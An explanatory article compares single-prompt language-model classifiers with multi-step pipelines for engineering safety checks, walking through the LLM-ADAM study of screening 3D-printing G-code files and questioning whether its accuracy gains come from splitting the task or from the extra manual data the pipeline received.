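# Splitting engineering safety classifications into steps: language-model pipelines compared with single prompts

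## What does it mean to split an engineering classification into steps?

An engineering safety classification puts a case into one of a few classes, such as "acceptable" or "defective". The case may be a program for a machine, a log of sensor readings, a building plan or a description of a car's braking function. Engineers classify cases by hand or with fixed rules. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in response to an input. A developer can give such a model the whole case and ask for the label. Or the developer can divide the work into steps, assign some to a language model and others to ordinary code, and take the label from the last step.

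### One prompt, one label

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, defines a prompt as an input to a generative model that guides its output. Software usually builds prompts from a template, a fixed text with a gap in it. The survey gives the example of a template for classifying tweets as positive or negative. The software inserts each tweet into the gap and sends the completed text to the model. A similar template for classifying machine programs as "acceptable" or "not acceptable" would make a single-prompt classifier, in which one call to a language model takes the case and returns the class label.

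A single prompt can contain many instructions and material for the model to work from. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts from public Python code. The average prompt had almost seven separate instructions, and about 89% included some material for the model to work from. This matters when interpreting a report that a pipeline beat a single prompt, because the term "single prompt" specifies very little beyond the number of model calls.

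### The four functions

Some desktop 3D printers melt a plastic filament and lay it down through a heated nozzle. A file for one of these printers might set the nozzle to 235 °C for PLA (polylactic acid) when the supplier recommends 190 to 220 °C, as 3D Printz's *Technical Data Sheet* does for its PLA. Is 235 °C acceptable?

With a single-prompt classifier, the developer pastes in the file, names the plastic and asks whether the file is acceptable. The model returns only a label, "not acceptable". To reach a sound answer, it has to find the temperature in the file, know a temperature range for PLA, compare the two and decide whether any excess over the range matters, all in one call.

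A decomposed pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps that together return the label. Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ADAM*, a pipeline that screens 3D-printing files, separate four functions, and the nozzle example passes through them like this:

1. Extraction turns the raw file into named values with units. The file contains a line such as `M104 S235`; the output is "nozzle temperature: 235 °C".
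2. Reference grounding takes the permitted range from a manual, standard or specification instead of from the model's memory. The output is "190 to 220 °C".
3. Numerical comparison calculates whether, and by how much, the value lies outside the range. Here 235 − 220 = 15, so the setting is 15 °C too high, which is half the width of the permitted range.
4. Judgement turns this evidence into a class label. Prusa's *Stringing and oozing*, a printer maker's help page, names very high printing temperature as a cause of stringing, the fine hairs of plastic that a leaking nozzle leaves across a print. The output is "not acceptable: risk of stringing".

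The comparison is well suited to ordinary code. A step that always gives the same output for the same input, as this code does, is a deterministic step. If the pipeline stores each step's output, it has an intermediate record of each step. An interface is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input.

Although the number is plainly out of range, this step still requires judgement, because out-of-range settings don't always produce defective parts. Eslaminia and colleagues deliberately included test files whose settings lay outside the nominal ranges but still printed acceptable parts. Temperature interacts with cooling, speed and the way the printer pulls filament back between movements. If "out of range" always meant "defective", a few lines of code could do the whole classification, and the last step wouldn't need a language model.

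Reference grounding is also harder than it looks, because recommended temperatures vary between PLA products. Prusa Polymers' *Technical datasheet Prusament PLA* (2022) recommends 210 ± 10 °C. Bambu Lab's *Bambu PLA Basic Technical Data Sheet* gives 190 to 230 °C, and its *Bambu PLA Tough Technical Data Sheet* (2026) gives 220 to 250 °C for a toughened variety.

| Filament | Recommended nozzle temperature | A setting of 235 °C |
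|---|---|---|
| 3D Printz PLA | 190–220 °C | 15 °C too high |
| Prusament PLA | 200–220 °C | 15 °C too high |
| Bambu PLA Basic | 190–230 °C | 5 °C too high |
| Bambu PLA Tough+ | 220–250 °C | in the middle of the range |

A model that relies on general knowledge of PLA may be wrong about the product on the spool, even if it is right about typical PLA. A pipeline can also err if it is given the wrong data sheet, because it will do the subtraction correctly but start from the wrong limit.

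### Between the two extremes

Most practical designs sit somewhere between the bare question and the full pipeline.

One option is to ask for written reasoning. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) describes chain-of-thought prompting as encouraging the model to generate intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer. For the nozzle, the model would write that the file sets 235 °C, that PLA usually prints at up to 220 °C, and that the excess is 15 °C, and only then give the label. All four functions appear in order, though the range still comes from memory and the model still does the subtraction. Many recent models reason before answering without being asked, so a single call can include intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists thinking as "always on" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and according to Anthropic's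 *Migration guide*, Fable 5.1 determines when and how much to think.

The developer can go further and spell out the steps inside the one prompt, which divides the task without a pipeline. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on a task outside engineering, labelling how well a reference text supports an answer. Every design used a single call, and each comparison kept the model, inputs and level of detail in the instructions the same. Some prompts told the model to break the answer into separate claims first, and another gave it one undivided set of criteria. The undivided version was more accurate on two of three datasets for all four models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1. On the third dataset, about common misconceptions, the claim-by-claim version was competitive, and it was significantly better for two of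 the models. Dividing a task within one prompt therefore does not reliably improve accuracy.

Another option is to put worked examples in the prompt. A prompt without examples is "zero-shot" and one with a few is "few-shot". For the nozzle, the examples might be four earlier files with their correct labels, including one at 225 °C that printed well. Such examples mostly inform the judgement, because they show where the line between harmless and harmful runs. They can have a large effect. In *Onnes*, Narisetty, Kattamanchi and Kore (2026) had a language model diagnose simulated faults in dilution refrigerators, the machines that cool superconducting quantum computers. Their system ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and made five calls per case. Adding six labelled examples and a majority vote over repeated answers, without changing the system's five roles, raised its accuracy at naming the fault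 from 0.685 to 0.990. The researchers attribute nearly all of the gain to the examples.

The developer can also paste the manual into the prompt. This provides reference grounding within a single call, because the model can read "190 to 220 °C" from the supplied text. The developer can also give the model a calculator. Schulhoff and colleagues call systems that use outside tools, such as calculators and web browsing, "agents". The model writes out the subtraction, software performs it and returns 15, and the model continues. The model then runs more than once, so "one call" here means one request from the user. The arithmetic is now deterministic, but the model still determines whether to use the calculator and which numbers to enter.

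| Design | Calls | Source of the range | Who does the subtraction | What a reviewer has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 1 | model's memory | model | label |
| Written reasoning | 1 | model's memory | model | label and the reasoning text |
| Worked examples | 1 | memory and the examples | model | label |
| Manual in the prompt | 1 | manual | model | label |
| Calculator | 1 request | model's memory | code, if the model asks for it | label and a log of the calculation |
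| Full pipeline | 2 or more | manual | code | label and an intermediate record for each step |

Deciding whether to split a classification thus involves at least four independent choices: how many calls to make, what information to supply, what to leave to code and which records to keep. A single call can include the manual, a calculator and worked examples, and can return a table of extracted values along with the label. A pipeline can consist of five language-model calls with no manual and no code.

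In a pipeline, the choice about information also includes what each later step sees. The judging step might receive the original file along with the comparison, or the comparison alone. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep the model, steps and instructions fixed and change only whether later steps can still see the original problem. Showing the problem to later steps again is called re-grounding.

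If a pipeline with the manual outperforms a single prompt without it, the improvement may come from the extra calls or entirely from the manual. Only a comparison that gives both designs the same model, information and examples can show whether the split itself helped.

### Errors that cost different amounts

Such a decision is safety-relevant partly because one kind of error is worse than the other. A false alarm is an acceptable case classed as defective or dangerous. For the printer file, it means a few minutes of checking. A missed defect is a defective or dangerous case classed as acceptable. It may spoil a print and waste a night of machine time, or have much worse consequences if the part later carries a load.

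Someone must also be accountable for the result. Medical device manufacturers, for example, must supply risk-management evidence in line with standards such as ISO 14971. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model in this field should prepare and link evidence but should not decide whether a device is safe. Qualified experts should inspect the source evidence before they accept a result, and should record their decision and reasons. An expert who receives only the words "not acceptable" can hardly do this without repeating the analysis. This is a problem of auditability, which is how well a reviewer can establish from the records what determined a decision and where it went wrong.

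When errors are unequal, a single overall score can also mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 printer files are acceptable and 10 are defective, so the base rate of defects is 10%. A classifier catches 8 of the defective files and misses 2. It passes 78 of the acceptable files and raises false alarms on the other 12.

- Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right: (78 + 8) / 100 = 0.86.
- Recall for "defective", the share of truly defective files that the classifier labels correctly: 8 / 10 = 0.80.
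- Precision for "defective", the share of "defective" labels that are right: 8 / (8 + 12) = 0.40.
- F1 for "defective", which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.53. The same formula gives 0.92 for "acceptable".
- Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes: (0.53 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.73.

A classifier that labels every file "acceptable" has an accuracy of 0.90, higher than in the previous example, although it misses every defect. Its recall for "defective" is 0, and its macro-F1 falls to 0.47 because macro-F1 gives the rare class the same weight as the common one. But macro-F1 does not account for how serious each kind of error is, so an engineer who would accept fifty false alarms to avoid one missed defect has to look at the recall of each class separately.

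### The two claims

People who build pipelines usually claim that splitting raises accuracy and makes decisions checkable. Both claims predate the engineering applications. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) linked several language-model calls so that the output of one became the input of the next, and had 20 people complete tasks with and without the chain, on the same model. Participants got better results with the chain about 82% of the time. They also rated it as more transparent, and some found faults by testing single steps. The model was much weaker than today's, and participants could correct the intermediate results by hand, which users of an automatic classifier normally cannot do before the label appears.

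Eslaminia and colleagues make both claims for 3D printing, while Narisetty and colleagues make only the second. In their tests, a single well-prompted call matched the five-role system at naming faults. They defend the five roles because a separate step can block a dangerous action and the log shows which role failed. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and see the field moving from single prompts towards pipelines. They find that many of these pipelines have had only limited testing, with too little evidence that their results are repeatable or traceable.

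The two claims need different evidence. A matched comparison on cases with known labels can settle the first for a given model and task. Establishing the second takes more than having records, because someone has to use them to trace a wrong decision to the step that caused it.

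## How does such a pipeline check a 3D-printing file?

LLM-ADAM, the 3D-printing pipeline that Eslaminia and colleagues published in May 2026, takes a print file and the names of the printer and the plastic, and returns one of five labels. The researchers left out photographs, sensor readings and operators' notes because they wanted to catch bad files before printing uses any plastic or machine time. Language models perform three of the steps, and ordinary code prepares the file and does the arithmetic.

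An earlier paper from the same group, *FDM-Bench* (Eslaminia, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models on print files with various faults, prompting the models directly without a pipeline. The LLM-ADAM study reuses that style of prompt for one of its single-prompt classifiers.

### The file and the five labels

Engineers call printing with melted filament "fused filament fabrication". The printer builds up the part layer by layer. The user starts with a 3D model of the part. A program known as a slicer cuts the model into layers and writes the instructions for the printer in a language called G-code. Here are a few lines from an invented file for a PLA part:

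```
M140 S60                 ; heat the bed to 60 °C
M104 S180                ; heat the nozzle to 180 °C
M106 S255                ; run the cooling fan at full speed
G1 X80 Y95 E0.52 F1800   ; move, feeding 0.52 mm of filament
; extrusion_multiplier = 1.16
```

A real file contains thousands of moves like the one in the fourth line. The printer ignores the last line because it starts with a semicolon, which marks a comment. Slicers write such comments to record the settings they used to generate the moves. The extrusion multiplier scales the amount of plastic, so a value of 1.16 means the printer feeds 16% more than it would at 1.

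A file can be valid G-code and still ruin the part. In under-extrusion, too little plastic comes out. Prusa's *Under-extrusion (Nextruder printers)*, a help page that covers one of the two printers in the study, describes layers with material missing and parts that break easily. In over-extrusion, too much plastic comes out, which scars the bottom layers and piles up plastic on the top ones, according to Prusa's *Extrusion multiplier calibration*. Warping happens when the plastic shrinks as it cools and the corners of the part lift off the bed. Stringing happens when a leaking nozzle leaves hairs of plastic. To limit it, printers use retraction, which Prusa describes as pulling the filament back before the nozzle travels and pushing it forward again afterwards. The fifth label, non-defective, covers everything that prints acceptably.

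Each defect has its own group of settings. To produce test parts, Eslaminia and colleagues varied the amount of plastic to cause under- and over-extrusion; adhesion, bed temperature and cooling to cause warping; and temperature, retraction and travel to cause stringing. They printed every file, compared the part by eye with a normal print and gave it one label. The pipeline also has to choose one label, so it cannot report that a part will both string and warp.

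### Shortening the file and extracting the values

G-code files can be too long or too expensive for a model to read in one call, so ordinary code shortens the file first. It keeps the configuration block, the start-up sequence, and the commands for the first three layers and the last layer. For a part 40 mm high with 0.2 mm layers, it keeps 4 of the 200 layers.

A language model, Extractor-LLM, then reads the shortened file and fills in a fixed schema, a form with the same named fields for every file. The fields cover temperatures, the amount of plastic, layer height, line width, nozzle and filament dimensions, retraction, travel, fan behaviour and bed adhesion. The model also infers the printer and the material, which could reveal that the file was sliced for a different machine. If the file has no value for a field, the model enters "null", a standard marker for missing data. Code can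 handle a null reliably, whereas it would have to interpret a sentence such as "retraction appears to be standard". The model can add notes about unusual commands or settings that the form doesn't cover.

The next step converts units where necessary. Many printers, for example, take fan speed as a number from 0 to 255, while people usually think of it as a percentage, so 255 becomes 100% and 204 becomes 80%. The multiplier for the amount of plastic also has two scales. Prusa gives its usual values as 0.9 to 1.1 in the slicer and 90 to 110 in the printer's own menu. If the code compared an unconverted 116 with a range of 0.9 to 1.1, it would subtract correctly but get a useless excess of 114.9, about 575 times the width of the range.

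### Turning manuals into ranges

A second language model, Reference-LLM, supplies the permitted ranges. It reads the documentation for the printer and the plastic and returns recommended ranges under field names that match the extractor's. Eslaminia and colleagues added this step after preliminary tests in which models working without the manuals gave some ranges that differed from those in the manuals. Fields that the manuals don't cover stay null here too. The model also collects warnings, advice about defects and remarks on how settings affect one another, which a pair of numbers can't express.

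The pipeline needs this step only once for each combination of printer and plastic. That saves work, but one misread range affects every file for that combination until someone notices. Someone also has to find and supply the right manuals, which the researchers list as a limitation. Supporting a new printer requires new documents but no change to the later steps. The researchers expect the design to work for other machines that run on text programs and have documented operating ranges, though each would need its own schema and tests. So far they have tried two printers, the Prusa MK4S and the Bambu Lab P1S, with two plastics, PLA and ABS.

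For the invented file, the two language models and the unit conversion might produce the following values. The nozzle range comes from 3D Printz's data sheet, the multiplier range is Prusa's usual one, and the other ranges are invented.

| Field | In the file | After unit conversion | Range from the manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed temperature | 60 °C | 60 °C | 50–65 °C |
| Extrusion multiplier | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.90–1.10 |
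| Nozzle temperature | 180 °C | 180 °C | 190–220 °C |
| Fan speed | 255 | 100% | null |
| Retraction length | null | null | 0.5–1.0 mm |

### The deviation table

Ordinary code now compares the two sets of values. Let v be the extracted value, L the lower limit of the range and U the upper limit. The deviation Δ is the distance from v to the nearest permitted value:

- Δ = L − v if v is below L
- Δ = 0 if v lies between L and U
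- Δ = v − U if v is above U

The code also divides the deviation by the width of the range, provided that the width is greater than zero:

- normalised deviation = Δ / (U − L)

It does this for each parameter that has both a numerical value and a finite range. In the example, three of the five fields qualify:

| Parameter | v | L | U | Width | Direction | Δ | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
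| Bed temperature (°C) | 60 | 50 | 65 | 15 | in range | 0 | 0 |
| Extrusion multiplier | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 | above | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Nozzle temperature (°C) | 180 | 190 | 220 | 30 | below | 10 | 0.33 |

The raw deviations of 0.06 and 10 have different units, so they cannot be compared directly. After normalisation, both settings lie outside their ranges by roughly a third of the range's width. Δ is never negative, so the table needs the "direction" column to show whether a nozzle is too cold or too hot.

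Normalised deviations still need careful interpretation, because they depend on the range each manual gives. The earlier setting of 235 °C has a normalised deviation of 0.75 against Prusament's range, 0.50 against 3D Printz's and 0.125 against the range for Bambu PLA Basic. Some of that variation reflects real differences between the plastics, and some may only reflect how cautious each supplier is. A deviation of 0.33 in temperature may also do less harm than one of 0.30 in the amount of plastic, because the number measures only distance from the documented range.

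### What the judge receives and returns

The last language model, Judge-LLM, receives the extracted values, the ranges, the deviation table and the shortened G-code. It also receives categorical flags, which suit on/off settings such as "retract on layer change" because these have no numerical deviation to calculate.

Giving the judge the G-code is a form of re-grounding. If a row in the table looks odd, the judge can check it against the original command, and it can also consider commands that the schema has no field for. But the design doesn't require the label to follow from the deviations, so the judge can also ignore the table and classify the file from the code, much as a single-prompt classifier would.

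The judge's answer also has fixed fields for the label, a confidence, a summary of the support for the label, the deviations it used, a rationale and citations of the evidence. For the invented file, the label might be "under-extrusion" with moderate confidence. The answer would then list the nozzle and multiplier deviations, with the rationale that the cold nozzle outweighs the extra plastic and a citation of the line `M104 S180`. Separate fields let an evaluator distinguish a wrong label from a right label with an incomplete rationale or a missing citation.

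### Why the table contains no defect labels

Code could easily have added a column of suspected defects, listing over-extrusion when the multiplier is above its range and under-extrusion when the nozzle temperature is below its range. For the invented file, the column would contain both diagnoses, which contradict each other.

The outcome depends on how the two settings combine. The multiplier makes the printer feed more plastic, but Prusa lists a printing temperature that is too low or too high as a possible cause of under-extrusion, and cold plastic is harder to push through a nozzle. The low temperature could hardly affect the extra feed, cancel it or more than cancel it, so the part might have too much plastic, about the right amount or too little. Eslaminia and colleagues included cases like this in their test files. In some, a raised flow of plastic, normally a strong sign of over-extrusion,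 came with other settings that led to under-extrusion or an acceptable part. They therefore put only measurements in the table and left the interpretation to the judge.

Cooling poses the same difficulty. PLA needs a lot of cooling, and Prusa's *Warping* suggests a faster fan if the corners of a PLA part lift. ABS normally needs little, so the same page suggests a fan speed of only 10 to 20% for small parts and steep overhangs that warp, and warns that too much air can lift the whole object. A faster fan can also weaken the bond between layers. The remedy is a hotter nozzle, so the right nozzle temperature depends partly on the fan speed. A table that compares each setting with its own fixed range cannot represent this dependence, although the notes from the manuals might mention it.

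Settings can combine badly even when each one is within its range. Prusa points out that the multiplier in the slicer and the flow rate in the printer's firmware adjust the same thing, and that changing one doesn't change the value of the other. If a file sets both to their usual maximum, 1.1 and 110%, the printer feeds 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the normal amount. If the schema has a field for each setting, both rows show a deviation of zero. The table keeps the raw values and the limits, so the judge could notice that both settings are at the top of their ranges, but to catch the problem it would also have to know that they multiply.

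### Why the researchers expected the split to help

Eslaminia and colleagues argue for the pipeline partly on the grounds that each step has a narrow, fixed output that someone can test separately. For example, they could compare the values extracted from 20 files with values they had recorded by hand, and find over 90% correct, without involving the judge.

The LLM-ADAM paper's main argument about accuracy is that the final call has less work to do. A single-prompt classifier has to perform all four functions in one free-form answer, while LLM-ADAM's judge receives the results of the first three and can concentrate on weighing the evidence. The judge has more to read, because it gets the values, ranges and deviations in addition to the same shortened G-code. The argument therefore depends on the extra material being easier to use than the code alone, which is plausible when a setting of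 180 °C comes with the information that it is 10 °C too low.

This argument involves two changes, because the judge no longer has to do arithmetic and also has the ranges from a manual. A single prompt could include those ranges too. The best version of LLM-ADAM labelled 87.5% of 200 test files correctly, but we can't tell from that figure alone which change mattered.

The researchers also expect the split to make errors easier to trace. If the label is wrong, a user can look through the stored outputs to see whether the extractor misread a value, the reference step produced a bad range, the comparison went wrong or the judge misinterpreted sound evidence. The user can compare the value with the file and the range with the manual, and redo the subtraction. The judgement is harder to check because a wrong label can come with a plausible rationale.

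### What the pipeline can miss

The deviation table omits any setting that lacks a value in the file or a range in the manuals. In the example, the fan speed has no range and the retraction length has no value. The judge still receives the fan speed of 100%, but has to assess it from a general idea of what PLA needs, which the reference step was meant to avoid. For the retraction length, one of the main influences on stringing, the judge has a range but no value to compare with it. A missing row doesn't mean that a setting is harmless, but a judge that reads only the table could easily treat it that way.

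Manuals also state limits in forms that don't fit the formula. For some of its older printers, Prusa gives only a maximum retraction length of 2 mm. Without a lower limit, the range isn't finite and gets no row unless the reference model fills in a zero.

Sometimes the manual gives a single recommended value, such as the 0.45 mm line width Prusa uses in its instructions for calibrating the multiplier. If the reference model turns this into a range from 0.45 to 0.45 mm, the width of the range is zero. A file with a line width of 0.50 mm then deviates by 0.05 mm, but it has no normalised deviation because the formula would require dividing by zero. The judge's input shows that the lines are too wide, but not whether 0.05 mm is a lot.

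A more serious gap is that shortening the file can remove a harmful command before it is checked. Suppose someone edits the 200-layer file by hand and adds a command at layer 100 that switches off the fan or cools the nozzle by 40 °C. The shortening code removes that layer, so neither the extractor nor the judge receives the command. The comments in the configuration block still record the slicer's original settings, and every row of the table can look normal. Eslaminia and colleagues want pre-print checks to catch malicious changes as well as accidents, but theirs would miss this one. Ordinary code could close much of the gap by scanning the complete file for temperature and fan commands before shortening it.

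An ordinary file can have the same problem. If the slicer keeps the fan off for the first few layers and starts it at layer 5, the first three layers contain no command to start it, and the command at layer 5 has been removed. The extractor then has to get the fan speed from the configuration block. If the speed isn't there, the extractor may report that the fan never runs.

Other causes of defects don't appear in the file. An operator can change the flow rate from the printer's menu during the print. Prusa notes that the printer gets no feedback on how much plastic leaves the nozzle, and traces under-extrusion to causes such as a badly seated nozzle, damp filament, or printing PLA in a closed enclosure when the room is warmer than 27 °C. Prusa also says that an open window or a nearby air conditioner makes warping more likely.

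Prusa gives the industry tolerance for filament diameter as 0.05 mm in either direction. Filament with the common diameter of 1.75 mm can therefore measure as little as 1.70 mm and still meet the standard, which reduces its cross-sectional area to (1.70 / 1.75)² = 0.944 of the nominal value. The printer then delivers about 5.6% less plastic than the file specifies, the same effect as lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.944. If the file's multiplier is already 0.90, the effective multiplier is about 0.85, which is below the usual range, even though the file's row in the table shows a deviation of zero.

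## How much more accurate was that pipeline, and was the comparison fair?

The best version of LLM-ADAM correctly labeled 175 of 200 test files, and the best single prompt correctly labeled 119. Eslaminia and colleagues attribute the difference to splitting the task. The difference is too large to be chance, but the single prompt had less information than the pipeline, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the split.

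### The files and the models

The researchers printed ten parts for each combination of two printers, two plastics and five classes, for a total of 200 parts. Each class has 40 parts, and four of the five classes are defective. To choose between models, they tested extraction on 20 files and screened complete pipelines and prompts on 40 files, two from each combination. They ran only the selected designs on all 200 files.

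The three models were GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. All three were affordable and could handle long inputs. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

GPT-5.4-mini was the best extractor. It had to find 18 values in each of 20 files, and 94.4% of its answers were within tolerance. That is 340 of 360 values, or about one wrong value per file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 91.1%. From then on, GPT-5.4-mini did the extraction in every pipeline, and the researchers varied only the model that read the manuals and the model that judged. This gave nine pipelines, with these accuracies on the 40 screening files:

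| Model that read the manuals | GPT-5.4-mini as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| Average | 72.5% | 82.5% | 85.8% | 80.3% |

Each file counts for 2.5 percentage points, so many of these pipelines differ by only one or two files. The choice of judge made a clear difference, with averages 13 points apart. The averages for the three models that read the manuals are only 2.5 points apart, which suggests that they did so about equally well. We can't tell from this how much the manuals helped, because all nine pipelines had them.

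### The single prompts

The researchers also used each model as a single-prompt classifier, with two prompts. In one, which followed the style of their earlier benchmark, FDM-Bench, they asked directly for the class. In the other, which they engineered more carefully, they told the model to extract the relevant signals from the file, compare the support for all five classes and choose the best-supported one. The engineered prompt therefore included several of the pipeline's steps in one call.

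| Model | FDM-Bench-style prompt | Engineered prompt | Pipelines with this model as judge (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.0% | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.5% | 57.5% | 85.8% |

Random guessing among five equally common classes would score 20%, so GPT-5.4-mini with the direct prompt did no better than chance. Better wording added 7.5 to 15 points, and the pipelines scored 28 to 45 points above that.

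Most of the pipelines combine models from different companies, which could give them an advantage over any single model. One pipeline in the grid uses GPT-5.4-mini for all three language-model steps. It labelled 30 of 40 files correctly, while the same model with the engineered prompt labelled 11 correctly, so mixing models can't explain this gap.

### What FDM-Bench had found

The direct prompt came from a much smaller test. For FDM-Bench, Eslaminia and colleagues printed a small bridge in PLA on a Prusa printer and changed the settings to produce defects. They gave four language models 16 of the print files, four from each of four classes: non-defective, under-extrusion, over-extrusion and "spaghetti". In a spaghetti print, the plastic comes out into the air and tangles, typically because the part has come loose from the bed.

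GPT-4o labelled 62% of the files correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B 44% each, and Llama-3.1-70B 31%. Chance was 25%. The researchers concluded that all four models had some ability to interpret G-code. The evidence is weak for Llama-3.1-70B, which labelled 5 of the 16 files correctly, because someone guessing at random would get at least 5 right about 37% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered "non-defective", and Llama-3.1-405B mostly answered "under-extrusion". When the researchers asked for a probability for each class instead of one label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently gave spaghetti a low probability, even for files that had produced it.

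The later study, LLM-ADAM, has five classes, two printers and two plastics, and it includes files designed to mislead anyone who relies on one setting. GPT-4o's 62% is therefore not evidence that the newer models in that study had got worse at this task.

### The result on all 200 files

For the final test, Eslaminia and colleagues chose three pipelines and the strongest single prompt, which was the engineered one with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

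| Design | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini reads the manuals, Gemini judges | 175 | 87.5% |
| Claude reads the manuals, Gemini judges | 166 | 83.0% |
| Claude reads the manuals, Claude judges | 158 | 79.0% |
| Gemini with the engineered single prompt | 119 | 59.5% |

How far could chance have shifted these figures? For an accuracy p measured on n files, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, with z = 1.96:

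- [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 82.2% to 91.4% for the best pipeline and 52.6% to 66.1% for the single prompt, so the two are far apart.

Both designs labelled the same files, so the uncertainty in the accuracy gap depends on how much their errors overlap. In the least favourable case, where the single prompt correctly labelled all 25 files that the pipeline got wrong, the 95% interval for the gap still runs from about 19 to 37 points.

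The 200 files include the 40 used for screening, which could also have raised the winners' scores. The overlap seems to have made little difference. If the models gave those 40 files the same labels in both rounds, the best pipeline got 140 of the other 160 right (87.5%) and the single prompt got 96 (60%).

These intervals account only for random variation in which files were sampled from a population like this one. The files come from one research group's methods for producing defects, on two printers with two plastics. A new printer or a different kind of fault could change the result by more than the intervals indicate.

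### Where the errors lie

The pipelines rarely mislabelled defective files. The best one correctly labelled 31 of the 32 defective screening files but only 4 of the 8 good ones, for a total of 35 out of 40. None of the six pipelines with a Claude or Gemini judge accepted more than 4 good files. When they wrongly classed a good file as defective, the judge had usually predicted warping or stringing.

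The overall score can hide a pipeline's failure to accept good files. With GPT-5.4-mini reading the manuals and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging, one pipeline had a screening accuracy of 80% but rejected all 8 good files, so anyone who relied on it would never have started a print. To reach that score, it must have named the defect correctly in all 32 defective files.

The final test has the same imbalance, with 160 defective files and 40 good ones. The best pipeline made 25 errors, and the researchers describe its recall on the defect classes as close to the maximum, so most of those errors must be false alarms. If it recognised defects at the same rate as in screening, it mislabelled about 5 defective files and rejected about 20 good ones. At those rates, its accuracy would fall to about 55% in a workshop where nine files in ten are good.

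Good files are hard to classify partly because some have out-of-range settings by design. The deviation table lists these settings, which might lead the judge to reject too many good files. The table can't be the whole explanation, because the single Gemini prompt had no table and accepted even fewer good files than the best pipeline. In FDM-Bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite bias and called too many parts non-defective.

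Eslaminia and colleagues consider the false alarms defensible because missing a defect is worse. By the same reasoning, some of the single prompt's errors are less serious than others. It often confused one defect with another. If it labels a stringing file as warping, the answer counts as wrong, but the operator still stops the print. The 28-point gap is for naming the defect correctly, and the gap for stopping bad files could be considerably smaller.

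### What the single prompt did not receive

The researchers credit the split with the improvement, and their results do count against two other explanations. Better wording closed only part of the gap, and the pipelines outperformed the single prompts with all three models. But the two designs also worked from different material:

| Material | Single prompt | Judge in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
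| Shortened G-code | yes | yes |
| Extracted values with converted units | no | yes |
| Permitted ranges from the manuals | no | yes |
| Warnings, defect advice and notes on interactions from the manuals | no | yes |
| Calculated deviations | no | yes |

A careful reader could work out the extracted values and the deviations from the file and the ranges. Supplying them saves the judge work, which is a real benefit of the split. The ranges and notes, however, come from documents that the single prompt didn't include.

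The preliminary tests, in which some ranges from the models' memory differed from the manuals, suggest that the manuals mattered. The results by printer and plastic, with 50 files in each row, also fit this explanation:

| Printer and plastic | Best pipeline | Single prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prusa MK4S, PLA | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Prusa MK4S, ABS | 88% | 52% | 36 points |
| Bambu Lab P1S, PLA | 90% | 56% | 34 points |
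| Bambu Lab P1S, ABS | 92% | 62% | 30 points |

The gap is smallest, at 12 points, for PLA on the Prusa. Gemini's training may already have covered the usual settings for that combination, in which case the manual would have added little. But the evidence for this is weak, because the gap comes from only six files and the pipeline was also least accurate on this combination.

In the extraction test, GPT-5.4-mini found 94% of the values when that was its only task, but with the engineered prompt it labelled only 27.5% of files correctly. Difficulty reading the file is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, unless the model reads much less accurately when it also has to classify. The other possible causes are the missing ranges, the comparison and the judgement, and the experiment changed all three together.

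### The missing controls

The most informative extra test would add the manuals to the engineered prompt, or the ranges and notes that the pipeline took from them, so that both designs had the same information. If Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored close to 87.5%, the manuals would explain most of the gap, but if it stayed near 60%, splitting the task into steps would explain most of it. The test would take one more call for each of the 200 files.

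Testing a prompt with the finished deviation table and the shortened file, but none of the notes, would show how much the table contributes. Another useful test would be to make the table without a language model. Ordinary code could read many of the settings from the slicer's comments, and a person could type in the ranges once for each printer and plastic. If the judge did just as well with that table, the system would need only one language-model call per file.

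Neither design received worked examples. The FDM-Bench paper had suggested adding them, and examples of good files with harmless deviations could help with the cases LLM-ADAM gets wrong. In the refrigerator study by Narisetty and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came from six examples.

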